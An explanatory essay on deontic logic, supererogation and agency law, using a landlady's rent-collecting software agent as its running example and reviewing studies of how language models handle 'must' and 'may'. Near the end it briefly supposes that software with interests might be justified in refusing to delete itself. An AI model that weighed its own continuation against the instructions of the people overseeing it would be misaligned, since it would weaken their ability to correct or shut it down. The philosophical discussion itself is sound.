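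Giving up inheritance also blocks some reasonable inferences. For example, an obligation to serve the notice and keep a copy should imply an obligation to serve the notice. If logicians restore all inferences of this kind and keep replacement, they get inheritance back, because whenever p implies q, p is equivalent to "p and q".

The derivation may also use "permitted" in two senses, neither of which makes both line 4 and line 7 true. Some logics of action call an act strongly permissible if every way of performing it has an acceptable outcome. "Strong" here doesn't mean that anyone has granted permission. In this sense, line 7 holds, because if every way of emailing or phoning is acceptable, then every way of emailing is too. But line 4 fails, because every way of emailing could be acceptable even if some way of changing the locks isn't. If "permitted" means only that some way of performing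 the act is acceptable, then line 4 holds and line 7 fails.

This answer is too demanding because it requires every way of doing an act to be acceptable. One way of emailing the tenant is to email him while changing his locks, so emailing is not strongly permissible, and hardly anything else is either. The logician Huimin Dong discussed this problem in a conference talk, whose abstract appears in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). If a permission to do one act extends to doing it together with any other act, it will conflict with any prohibition on the other act. Dong proposes adding a notion of what is normal. Roughly, a permission to email would then cover only the normal ways of emailing, so an agent who planned to change the locks at the same time could not rely on it.

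The philosopher Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics gives up replacement, the rule that lets logicians swap logically equivalent statements. Fine interprets the command "Sing or dance!" by asking which actions exactly comply with it, with no irrelevant parts. If we treat permissions the same way, a permission to email covers emailing and nothing more. A permission either to email and change the locks or to email without changing them is logically equivalent to it, but would cover different acts. Giving up replacement makes the logic harder to use.

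Dong's approach and Fine's both fit the way sensible people read instructions. A clerk told "you may email or phone" will feel free to choose either, but she won't add alternatives to the list or think that permission to phone covers phoning at three in the morning.

### Whether language models draw these inferences

A software agent built on a language model has to work out from ordinary sentences what it may and must do. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on this kind of inference with 640 problems based on eleven patterns. Each problem gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to say whether the hypothesis follows. Some of the sentences agree with common sense, some contradict it, and some contain invented verbs such as "flibbertigibbet".

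OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall. It gave the expected answer to 84% of the problems when it had only the instructions, and to 97% when the prompt also included a solved example of each pattern. It did better on sentences that agreed with common sense (94%) than on those that contradicted it (72%), although the logic was the same.

The models had surprising difficulty with the simplest inference, from "you must" to "you may", which holds in the traditional scheme because whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted this inference in only 57% of cases, yet it always accepted the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". GPT-4o-mini and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 accepted the inference from "must" to "may" in 38% of cases, and the larger Llama 3.3 in 82%.

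Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. One problem asks whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, on the ground that "can choose to" makes it sound optional, and many people would agree. But "can choose to" is only one of five permission phrases that Ozeki and colleagues list. If they used the five about equally often, it appears in about 12 of the 60 problems of this type, so it can explain only about 12 of GPT-4o's 26 errors. The model may also have read "and you need not" into other phrases, as people often do in conversation.

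Asking the model to reason step by step didn't reliably help. When GPT-4o answered directly, it inferred "obligatory to omit" from "not permitted" in 72% of cases, but when it reasoned first, it did so in only 32%.

The benchmark also includes free choice and the weakening step in line 4. Its expected answers follow ordinary intuition, so a model should accept free choice but reject the step from "you may eat cake" to "you may eat cake or cookies". The exact scores are uncertain because the results table appears to have the columns for these two inferences swapped. It conflicts with both the paper's discussion and a printed example. According to the discussion, the models generally accepted both inferences. If the columns are swapped, Llama 3.3 accepted both every time when it had no examples. Together, the two steps make everything permitted, but nobody has shown that a model draws that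 conclusion, and people who accept both steps don't usually draw it either.

GPT-4o gave the expected answer by rejecting Ross's inference from "must p" to "must p or q" in 40% of cases without examples and in all cases with them. One of the examples was Ross's own case of posting or burning a letter, so the perfect score is little evidence that the model could work out the answer unaided. The inference is also valid in standard deontic logic, so the 60% of answers marked wrong are not clear logical errors.

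Another set of problems involves cases that the stated rule doesn't cover. If all first-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student, it doesn't follow that she need not submit any, since another rule might require her to. GPT-4o did particularly badly on this pattern. A model that makes this mistake treats the rules it has seen as the only rules. That might be right for an agent whose principal has told it that it has seen them all, but it is risky for an agent that has read only one of several documents.

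### Whether models notice a breach

An agent also needs to recognise when somebody has broken a rule. Psychologists study this with a puzzle devised by Peter Wason in 1966. People see four cards, each with information on both sides, and say which ones they must turn over to check a rule. If the rule is "if a card has an odd number on one side, the other side has a capital letter", the right choices are the odd number and the small letter, because only those cards could reveal a violation. Fewer than one person in ten gets this right. People do much better with a rule such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the right choices are the card showing blood and the card showing no gloves.

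*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 problems with rules about what people must or must not do and 80 with descriptive rules. Each problem required the model to choose cards, and an answer counted only if it chose exactly the right ones. All nine models did better on the rules about conduct, by 5 to 45 percentage points. When the prompt included no examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved all the problems about conduct and 70% of the others. The smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, solved 17.5% of the problems about conduct and 12.5% of the others.

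Abe and colleagues conclude that models, like people, reason better about norms than about descriptive rules. But their descriptive rules pair numbers and letters arbitrarily, while a rule about blood and gloves makes sense to anyone who knows something about hospitals. The models may have done better because the content was familiar rather than because the rule contained "must". To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test models on sensible descriptive rules and arbitrary rules about conduct.

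Several models tended to pick cards that matched the words of the rule and to overlook the word "not". When a rule said that people must not do something, Llama 3.3 always chose the card that could reveal a breach, which showed someone doing it. When a rule said that people must do something, it chose the card showing someone failing to do it in only 47.5% of cases. An agent with the same weakness would catch a clerk who enters a flat after being told not to, but might miss one who never sends a required reminder. The stronger reasoning models in the study, gpt-oss-120b and the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, found both kinds of card every time.

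The puzzle covers only obligations and prohibitions. It doesn't test whether a model can tell that a permission leaves someone free not to act.

### How models respond to words such as "must"

Words like "must" and "should" don't always state duties. "You should try the soup" is a recommendation, and "I must happily attend the parade" expresses enthusiasm. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether such words lead models to interpret sentences as obligations when they aren't. They inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" into sentences about everyday life, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and asked the models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expressed an obligation.

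GPT-4o classified 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic without words such as "must" and "have to", and 98% with them. The figure rose from 4% to 96% for GPT-4o-mini, and from at most 2% to between 54% and 89% for four other models. "Must" had the largest effect and "have to" the smallest.

People respond to these words too, but less strongly. In a survey of 100 people, adding "must" to everyday sentences raised the average obligation rating from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5, while GPT-4o's score rose from 0.1 to 4.9. The comparison is rough because the people's scale started at 1, while GPT-4o's evidently started lower.

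The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. "I must play with the boy's cars" contains a word of obligation, so a model that calls it deontic may be classifying the wording correctly without attributing a duty to the speaker. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and one other model answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Other models still answered yes more often when the word was present. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason cut the average rate of positive answers on everyday sentences containing words like "must" from 88% to 28%.

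The bias could still matter in practice. If the landlady writes "you should probably send a friendly reminder first", she may be giving advice and leaving the decision to the agent. A model that reads every "should" as a duty would treat the reminder as required.

When they write, models also seem to use words of obligation less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, counts words and phrases such as "must", "should" and "have to" in texts by people and by models. In short stories written from the same prompts, the rate per 10,000 words was 25.7 for people, 7.6 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In student essays, it was 52.9 for the students and 25.3 for GPT-4o. People also used these words more often in question-and-answer texts and news-style narratives, but the differences were smaller.

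The gap depends on the word and the type of text. Averaged over the question-and-answer texts and the narratives, people wrote "have to" three times as often as the models did, but the models used "must" and "need to" slightly more often than people. In the student essays, though, GPT-4o hardly used "need to". Hart and colleagues suggest that models have picked up the style of formal prose, in which writers less often tell each other what they have to do.

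This doesn't show that models leave obligations out, since a sentence like "Post the letter by Friday" states a requirement without using any of the counted words. Some uses of the counted words state no requirement, as when a character in one story says someone "must be a witch". Hart and colleagues didn't count "may" or "allowed", so their figures don't show whether models express permission differently from people. Their findings don't conflict with those of Park and colleagues, since a model could rarely use "must" and still take it very seriously when someone else writes it.

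### Why these errors don't predict conduct

Most of the models in these tests are old, so the percentages are poor estimates of how current models would do. The five models in the benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4) date from 2024, as do the models that Park and colleagues tested. The gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dates from 2026, but Hart and colleagues studied only how it writes. Developers have released far stronger models since 2024. Some 2025 models scored perfectly on Wason's puzzle, which suggests that at least some of these errors disappear as models improve.

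Even up-to-date figures would not show how an agent behaves, because all these studies examined text, and in none of them could a model do anything that affected anyone. An agent could deny that "must" implies "may" and still serve every notice the landlady requires, because the task doesn't depend on that inference. It could also answer every question about what its instructions forbid correctly, yet do the forbidden thing while pursuing some other goal.

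A model's answers also depend on how people ask the question. GPT-4o's score on Ross's inference rose from 40% to 100% when the prompt included a few examples. A working agent reads long instructions, files and messages that look nothing like a test question. Park and colleagues found similar variation with 110 short scenarios they wrote, in which an obligation conflicts with an emergency. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has to leave town for a family emergency, and the question is whether the volunteer must still keep the commitment. Adding "must" had only a small, inconsistent effect on the models' answers, although the same kind of word had greatly changed how they classified isolated sentences.

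An agent's conduct also depends on the software around the model. If the letting office's system never shows the agent the emergency contacts, the agent won't write to the sister, even if it takes the lack of a prohibition as permission. Much more depends on the model when the system gives it every address and lets it send messages freely. Researchers therefore also test agents by giving them tasks and tools and recording what they do. The landlady could test her software by giving it a copy of the ledger, the tenant's file and a mailbox that delivers nothing, then checking whom it writes to.

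## What an actor ought to do among permitted acts

Even if the landlady's software passes that test and writes only to people it may write to, it still has to decide what to do about the tenant in hospital. It may serve the notice today, send him a reminder first, or send the reminder with a form for a local council hardship grant for people who fall ill. Her instructions allow all three and require none, so the software can't choose by following them alone.

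According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, "ought" sometimes means "is required to" and sometimes picks out the best of the permitted acts. The word can therefore hide the difference between what is required and what is best. Perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, although you are required only to send a card. In the second sense, an autonomous agent could meet every requirement and still not do what it ought to do.

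### Acts beyond duty

An act is supererogatory if it is good to do, goes beyond what duty requires, and is not wrong to omit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces the word to the Latin for paying out more than is due. Catholic theologians taught that the surplus merit of the saints could help save other people. Luther and Calvin objected that nobody does even as much as duty requires. The modern debate began in 1958, when the British philosopher J. O. Urmson described a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. Urmson thought that the traditional division of acts into obligatory, optional and forbidden had no proper place for this act. Calling it optional puts it in the same class as trivial choices, such as which boot to lace first.

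Most philosophers now also require a supererogatory act to be morally better than some other permitted act. But if it is morally better for the soldier to throw himself on the grenade, he seems to have stronger reasons to do it, and it isn't obvious why he is permitted to stay where he is.

The usual explanation for why a person may decline to do the best act is that it would require too great a sacrifice. Dorsey (2013) quotes the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought such acts would normally be duties if they did not expose the person doing them to loss or risk. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own projects and interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Roughly, you may choose a worse outcome if it is worse by no more than a fixed multiple of what you would lose by choosing the better one. Suppose the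 multiple is three, and a rescue would make the outcome 10 units better but the rescuer would lose 4. She may decline, because 10 is less than 12. If she would lose only 3, she would have to go. Scheffler argued that people care about their own lives out of all proportion to how much those lives matter impartially, and that morality should reflect this.

Shelly Kagan attacked such options in *The Limits of Morality* (1989). He acknowledged that most people believe in them, but he wanted a justification. People care more about their own projects, which explains why they find sacrifice hard but doesn't show that they may refuse it. It is also hard to explain how the size of the sacrifice could make a rescue optional. If the rescuer's reasons to protect herself outweigh the stranger's need, the rescue looks like a mistake, and if they don't, refusing looks wrong. Kagan also objected that Scheffler's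 multiplier, taken alone, allows too much. If it permits someone to let a stranger die to avoid a large enough loss, it also permits them to kill a stranger to avoid that loss.

A few philosophers deny that what we ought to do depends at all on how much we would sacrifice. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, considered the view that whether we ought to save a stranger's life cannot depend on whether we would lose an arm by doing so. He attributed it to Godwin, who also denied that anyone could have a right to do wrong, and to "the sterner Utilitarians". He thought most people who hold this view would conclude that we must give up the arm. He expected few others to accept it without further argument, and Kagan's book is largely an attempt to supply that argument.

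Joseph Raz had offered a different account of options in 1975. He suggested that a person can have a permission not to act on the balance of reasons, which he called an exclusionary permission. The stranger's need still favours the rescue, and nothing outweighs it, but the rescuer may disregard it when she decides. The counterpart of this permission is an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who promises their partner to consider only their daughter's good when spending a bonus. The pleasure of owning an espresso machine remains a reason to buy one, but this person may not act on it.

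Raz's proposal explains how an act can be best and still optional, but it doesn't explain what entitles the rescuer to disregard the stranger's need in deciding what to do. She could hardly disregard it if the rescue required no sacrifice from her, so the injury she would suffer must be what entitles her to do so. A theory of options has to explain how the injury does this.

### Reasons that require and reasons that justify

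The philosopher Joshua Gert distinguishes a reason's requiring strength, its power to make the alternatives wrong, from its justifying strength, its power to make an act permissible. For example, if a stranger is trapped in a burning building and anyone who goes in will be burned, the stranger's need could make it permissible to go in without making it wrong to stay out.

| Reason | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
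|---|---|---|
| For rescuing: the stranger will live | 5 | 10 |
| For refraining: the rescuer will avoid injury | 2 | 8 |

On a principle that several of Gert's successors defend, an act is permitted if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of each alternative. Rescuing is permitted because its justifying strength of 10 exceeds refraining's requiring strength of 2, and refraining is permitted because its justifying strength of 8 exceeds rescuing's requiring strength of 5. If the fire is out and the rescuer can walk in safely, nothing justifies refraining any more. Rescuing still has a requiring strength of 5 because the stranger's life is at stake, so it becomes obligatory.

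In this example, the reason for rescuing is stronger by either measure, yet the rescuer may refrain. Gert accepts this result in "Fitting the view into the contemporary debate", a chapter of his book *Brute Rationality* (2004), although he says it conflicts with a good deal of current philosophical dogma. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes him as saying that however strong the justification for an act becomes, this alone never makes the act required. Even if the burns had a justifying strength of 1,000, the rescuer would still be free to go in. Gert was writing about what it is rational to do, and other philosophers have applied the idea to morality.

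Distinguishing requiring strength from justifying strength also explains why options are stable. If every reason had a single strength, both acts would be permitted only when the two reasons were exactly equal, and the slightest change in either would make one act required. Suppose the stranger is holding a small dog, which raises the requiring strength of the rescue to 6. The rescuer may still refrain, because her reason for refraining has a justifying strength of 8. She may not refrain if there are several strangers and the requiring strength of saving them all is 9.

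The philosopher Ruth Chang explains this stability without giving reasons two strengths. She thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A career in law and one in philosophy might be on a par, and an extra $100 a year for the philosopher would not settle the choice. Parity is plausible for careers, but the rescue is plainly better than standing by. In *Requiring and justifying*, Gert argues that his distinction does better than both this kind of incomparability and Raz's exclusionary permissions.

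Daniel Muñoz's two strengths don't by themselves determine which permitted act is best. He also uses requiring strength to rank permitted acts, so the rescue is better because its requiring strength is 5 and the alternative's is 2. Other philosophers add a third strength, which makes an act more admirable without helping to require or permit it.

Kagan could still ask why an injury to the rescuer should justify refusing a rescue without requiring her to refuse. The numbers match what most people believe about rescues, but they give no reason to think those beliefs are correct. One natural answer is that the injury is the rescuer's own, so she may accept it or refuse it, much as a creditor may forgive a debt or collect it. If this is right, the person who would bear the loss is the one who has the option.

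Whether avoiding harm to yourself justifies a choice also depends on the alternatives. In a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you pass the burning building. You can rescue the child inside and be badly burned, keep your promise, or stand and watch. If the rescue were the only alternative, you would be permitted to watch. But you would also avoid the burns by going to the café, so they can't justify watching instead of keeping your promise. Your promise therefore makes watching wrong, even though your much stronger reason to save the child doesn't do so by itself.

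### Saving one when you could save two

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, restates a puzzle that the philosopher Joe Horton published in 2017 about rescues that require great sacrifice. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice both your arms to save either one child or both. It seems that you may do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, since saving the second would require no further sacrifice. But if doing nothing is permitted and saving one is wrong, then it seems that someone who is not going to save both ought to save neither, which would be a strange thing to tell a person who is ready to give up her arms for one child.

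Horton's own solution depends on whether you are willing to lose your arms. If you are not, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, that loss no longer excuses you from saving the other, so you ought to save both.

Pummer finds two difficulties in Horton's view. The first is that anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that nobody who makes one does more than duty requires. Pummer thinks this might be acceptable. The second seems more serious to me. Suppose one person is willing to give up her arms but keeps them, while another never considers giving up his. Horton's view implies that she acts wrongly and he does not.

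Pummer rejects the step from the first two judgements to the third. That step assumes that if one act is permitted and another is wrong, you ought to do the permitted one once you have ruled out every other option. This often gives the right result. For example, if you are not going to say something nice, you should say nothing rather than something nasty. But suppose that pressing one button will save a hundred children and drop you into a pit of red-hot coals, while pressing a second will do the same and also save another child's foot. You may press neither, but it would be wrong to press the first, because the second also saves the foot without harming you any more. The principle then implies that if you won't save the foot, you ought to let a hundred children die.

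Pummer concludes that you have a conditional permission to save one child or neither if you are not going to save both. This doesn't make it permissible to save only one, just as the advice "if you are going to murder someone, do it gently" doesn't make gentle murder permissible.

Gert's two strengths can produce the same result. Suppose that each child's life has the strengths in the table, that strengths add up, and that keeping your arms has a requiring strength of 3 and a justifying strength of 15.

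- Doing nothing is permitted, because 15 exceeds the 10 that the two lives together require.
- Saving one instead of both is wrong. Both acts save the first child and cost you your arms, so neither fact favours one over the other. The second child's life requires 5, and nothing justifies leaving that child to die.
- If you exclude saving both, saving one is permitted because 10 exceeds 3, and saving neither is permitted because 15 exceeds 5.

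In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer turn this method into a general rule. They set aside the excluded act, then compare the remaining acts by their two strengths. Pummer's earlier rule allowed any act that was permitted anyway, plus the best of those remaining. In Kamm's case, that rule would require someone who won't keep a lunch date to run into the fire. The new rule still lets her stand and watch, given that she won't keep the date. The excluded act can also still affect how we judge the others. Arriving at a fancy-dress party without a costume may insult the host if you could have worn one, even after you have decided not to.

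Aleks Knoks and David Streit (in the conference volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues) reach Pummer's verdict in a formal logic. They also show that the puzzle is a problem for a well-known approach that ranks outcomes from best to worst and permits everything above a certain line. On that approach, a wrong act can never be better than a permitted one. Yet saving only one child seems better than saving none, even though saving only one is wrong and saving none is permitted.

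Muñoz and Pummer report that Christian Barry, Seth Lazar and Chris Tucker accept the verdict Pummer wants to avoid, that it is morally better to save neither child than to save only one. Pummer allows that saving only one may show disrespect to the child left behind, but he replies that it is still heroic. I think he is right, because the child who lives has no reason to wish that the rescuer had saved neither. Other critics doubt that it is always wrong to do less good for the same sacrifice. This doubt is stronger when the acts help different people, for example when you could save either one child or five others.

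That dispute has practical consequences for charity. Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, argue that people who are going to give to charity ought to choose the charity that would do the most good with their gift. One of their principles is that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for one good when the same sacrifice would bring about a greater one. They admit that this principle is controversial and also defend a less controversial version.

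### An actor with nothing to lose

A clerk at the letting office might have to stay an hour late and miss her train to help the tenant apply for the grant. Most people would call her help kind but optional. Software could find the form and fill in the tenant's details in seconds. If the landlady's instructions allow the software to help, is helping optional for it too?

Scheffler's formula implies that an actor that loses nothing must always bring about the best outcome it can, because any multiple of zero is zero. On Gert's account, software with nothing to lose is like the rescuer who can walk in safely. Muñoz and Pummer make the same point about people: if you could save someone's life without losing anything, you would have to do it. None of these philosophers was discussing software, so applying their views to it is an inference. If software has no interests that an act could set back,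 many acts that are optional for a clerk would be required of it, or of the people who decide how it behaves.

An actor like this would still have some options. If two tenants need the same help equally badly, it may start with either, and if two ways of helping are on a par, it may choose either. But it may not do less good in order to spare itself.

The argument assumes that help requiring no sacrifice is obligatory unless something else counts against it. This is convincing when a life is at stake, and fairly convincing for a grant that might keep a sick man in his home. It is much less convincing for small favours. A friendly line at the end of a reminder might cheer the tenant up, but hardly anyone would say that leaving it out is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a dispute about whether supererogatory acts always involve a sacrifice. A person's small favours can be said to take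 a little time or attention, but that explanation isn't available for software. If the friendly line is optional for software too, the reason might be that some benefits make an act better without making it required. This is the third strength that some philosophers propose, but Muñoz and Pummer reject it.

The philosopher Stephen White raises a worry about responsibility that doesn't depend in the same way on how much people must give up. He objects that requiring people to justify every purchase for themselves against the suffering the money could have relieved would make them morally responsible for all of that suffering. Similarly, one might argue that software used to collect rent isn't responsible for every need it could discover in the city. That would excuse it from searching the internet for strangers to help, but it is a weaker excuse for ignoring the tenant whose file it has open.

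#### Costs to the principal

The software might lose nothing by helping the tenant, but the landlady could. Suppose the council takes a month to decide on a grant, and sending the form means holding back the notice until then, so she would lose a month's rent. If the reason to help the tenant has a requiring strength of 5 and her loss has a justifying strength of 8, she may help him or decline. The software can't ignore her loss just because the loss isn't its own.

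But the software doesn't acquire the landlady's option either. If the option exists because people may accept or refuse their own losses, she is the one to exercise it. A clerk who gave away a month of her rent would not be generous, since the money is not the clerk's. So if the landlady hasn't said what she wants, the software should ask her. It may also owe her loyalty and care as her agent, which would be a separate reason not to give her money away.

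She might object to the form even if it cost her nothing, because the software is hers. Pummer considers whether people have a prerogative to use their property as they please, whatever the cost. He thinks any such prerogative is limited and would not justify using your property to save one person when you could save many at the same cost. Suppose she decides to help by setting aside £500 for tenants in trouble, and the software can use it to keep either one family or two in their homes. She was free to give nothing, but the reasoning in Horton's puzzle suggests that the software should help both families, unless she has told it otherwise.

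This reply is weak when an act costs her almost nothing. If the form can go out with the reminder and the notice will follow on the same day either way, she loses a fraction of a penny.

#### Limits on the software's judgement

The software might also be wrong about what would help. The tenant may already have applied, or he may not want the council to know about his debts. A clerk who misjudges this upsets one tenant, but software could make the same mistake with every tenant in arrears on the same afternoon.

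Such risks are reasons against helping, but they don't give the software a free choice. If the likely harm outweighs the likely benefit, it should hold back, and otherwise it should help. Doubt may therefore turn a duty to help into a duty to refrain or to ask first, leaving few acts optional. Raz's exclusionary reasons work in a similar way. One of his examples is a woman who hears of an investment late at night and refuses even to consider it, because she is too tired to trust her judgement. The landlady could have the same kind of reason to tell her software not to act on its own estimate of what is best for tenants, which would restrict it further.

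What the software ought to do now also depends on what it will do later. Philosophers discuss the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but will never write it if he accepts. It isn't clear that he ought to accept. Similarly, if the software can start a grant application but will drop it when the council asks for a doctor's letter, the tenant might be better off if the software gave them a telephone number instead.

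The people who build the software do bear costs, and they may have options that it lacks. Designing a machine to make extra rescues takes money and time, so building one might be supererogatory even if the machine, once built, would have no excuse for failing to make them.

#### Uncertainty about its interests

All of this assumes that the software has no interests that its actions could harm. If some software does have interests, it might be justified in refusing an act that harms them. Permanently deleting itself to free some memory might be such an act, but filling in a form probably isn't.

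Doubt about whether the software has interests doesn't obviously permit it to refuse to help. Helping may be obligatory if it has no interests, since it would sacrifice nothing, and may be optional but still good if it has some. Helping is therefore permitted either way, while refusing might be wrong. This doesn't show that the software should always help, because the same reasoning would commit people to every large sacrifice they aren't quite sure they may refuse.

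The doubt about whether the software has interests matters more to the people who give it instructions. If it does have interests, they could be treating it badly by requiring it to accept any loss for any benefit, however small. So they have some reason not to make it delete itself to save a tenant a few minutes, but no similar reason to stop it from sending him the form.

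## What a principal's authorisation changes and what it leaves alone

The landlady's software can send a form, a reminder or a notice in her name only because she has authorised it to act for her. Authorising someone can combine up to three separate acts.

- She may waive a claim of her own. Other people have a duty to her not to read her rent ledger. When she lets the agent read it, the agent no longer has that duty.
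- She may confer a power to bind her, so that the agent's acts change her legal position. A notice that the agent serves then ends the tenancy just as her own notice would.
- She may impose a duty to act, called a mandate. An agent with a mandate to serve the notice fails her if it leaves the notice unsent.

An authorisation can waive a claim, create a duty or confer a power without doing the other two. If a landlord lets her nephew read the ledger for a school project, she waives a claim, but he has no power to end anyone's tenancy and no duty to read the ledger. If she hires a letting office to look for a new tenant but insists on signing the lease herself, the office has a duty to look but no power to bind her. If she gives her sister a power of attorney before a long holiday, in case something comes up, the sister can end tenancies in her name but has no duty to use that power.

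### Authority and mandate in German and American law

Nineteenth-century jurists commonly treated an agent's authority as part of the contract of mandate. They thought an agent could bind his principal because the principal had told him to act. The German jurist Paul Laband rejected this view in 1866, in an article on representation under the new German commercial code. The code let a merchant appoint a general commercial agent, called a Prokurist, and set the scope of his authority, so private limits on that authority had no effect on outsiders.

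Suppose a merchant tells his Prokurist to buy no more grain this year, and the Prokurist buys another shipload. The merchant has to pay the seller, although he can hold the Prokurist responsible for disobeying. The Prokurist had the power to buy and a duty not to use it, so his power can't have depended on his instructions. A commission agent, by contrast, has a duty to buy for his client, but he buys in his own name and so doesn't bind the client to the seller. Laband concluded that authority and mandate are separate but often happen to coincide.

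The German Civil Code deals with authority and mandate in different books. It allows a sixteen-year-old to act as someone's agent without her parents' consent, although she would normally need their consent to take on a mandate. This makes sense if authority alone imposes no duties on her. The separation isn't complete, because authority normally ends when the relationship behind it ends. The Code also protects the person who receives an agent's notice. If a landlady's agent gives a tenant notice without producing a document that proves its authority, he can make the notice ineffective by promptly rejecting it for that reason, unless the landlady had already told him about the agent.

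American law keeps permission and power closer together. Under the American Law Institute's summary of that law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts often follow, an agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to do so. A private ban therefore ends the agent's actual authority to do what is banned. But the agent may still bind the principal through apparent authority, which depends on what the other party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. If the landlady tells her tenants that the clerk decides who gets extra time to pay, and then privately tells the clerk to grant none, a tenant who hasn't heard of the ban can rely on an extension from the clerk. An agent's duty to act comes from what it has agreed to do, not from either kind of authority.

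Actual authority also includes what lawyers call implied authority, which covers acts the principal never mentioned. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, to arrive by 10 a.m., for no more than $100. A private courier charges $95 and the postal service $75. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably choose the courier. If it spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself. Implied authority falls between the open and closed rules for reading silence, since the agent may do things the principal didn't mention, but only those it reasonably believes the task requires.

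### What a principal cannot authorise

A principal can waive only her own claims. The landlady can let the agent into her office but not into the tenant's flat, because the claim that people stay out of the flat belongs to the tenant while he lives there. She also can't pass on a permission she lacks. If the law forbids her to cut off the tenant's heating, she can't make it permissible for an agent to do so. Roman lawyers had a maxim that nobody can transfer a greater right than he has.

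An agent that wrongs a third party therefore can't defend itself by pointing to its instructions. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent is liable to third parties for its own torts (civil wrongs such as trespass or fraud), even if it acted with actual authority. If the clerk enters the flat on the landlady's orders and takes the tenant's television, the tenant can sue the clerk, and usually the landlady too. Contracts work differently. When the clerk orders a boiler in the landlady's name, she owes the price and the clerk normally owes nothing.

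Sometimes the principal's permission does protect the agent. Suppose a lease allows the landlady to enter the flat after a day's warning to check the boiler. A plumber she sends doesn't trespass, because the tenant agreed to inspections and nobody expected her to do them herself. Under the earlier *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an agent may do what would otherwise be a tort if the principal is privileged to have an agent do it, but the agent doesn't share the principal's immunities. For example, a local taxi driver who speeds because a diplomat told him to hurry can still be fined.

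A principal can't escape her own duties by using an agent either. If the landlady had promised the tenant to wait until the new year, she would break her promise by having the clerk serve notice in October, although the clerk promised him nothing. Whether the clerk wrongs the tenant as well depends on whether people have a duty not to help others break their promises.

### Permissions that may be personal

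Some permissions may depend on who is acting. Suppose a gust of wind throws a man off a roof, and he will crush you unless you use force that will kill him. He has done nothing wrong, and one person will die in either case. Many people think you may still defend yourself. In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020) and earlier articles, the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that you may give your own life special weight here. This permission resembles Scheffler's permission to refuse large sacrifices, but it also allows you to harm someone. A passer-by has no comparable reason to prefer your life to the falling man's, so it is unclear whether you could authorise the passer-by, or a bodyguard, to kill the man for you.

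In *Permissible Rescue Killings* (2009), Cécile Fabre argues that a victim's interest in staying alive supports both a permission to defend herself and a power to transfer that permission to a rescuer. This has some force, since a permission that only the strong can use is little help to someone who can't move. But if Quong is right, the permission rests on each person's special relation to her own life. A contract gives the bodyguard a reason to protect you without making your life his own. The falling man also hasn't agreed to anything, unlike the tenant, whose agreement to inspections let the plumber rely on the landlady's permission.

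The answer may also depend on how much the delegate decides. If you press a button and a machine fires, you are using a tool to act on your own permission. If the machine judges for itself whose life to save, its designers need to explain why it may favour yours. This problem doesn't arise when the attacker is a murderer, because anyone may stop him and needs no permission from the victim to do so.

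Milder kinds of partiality seem to pass easily to agents. The landlady may look for a new tenant who will pay a high rent, and her agent may bargain just as hard for her, although it gains nothing from the rent. But applicants normally have no claim to a lower rent. A permission to favour oneself is hard to pass on when using it means treating someone in a way he would normally have a claim against.

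### Spending someone else's money

The landlady may waste her own money. If she wants gold taps in the hallway washroom, she doesn't owe it to anyone to buy cheaper ones. But an agent she authorises to spend up to £500 on repairs isn't free to waste her money, even if she never mentioned taps, because it owes her loyalty and care.

Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit and not its own. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference. Care requires reasonable effort. An agent that pays the first plumber in the directory three times the usual price may breach this duty even if it gains nothing.

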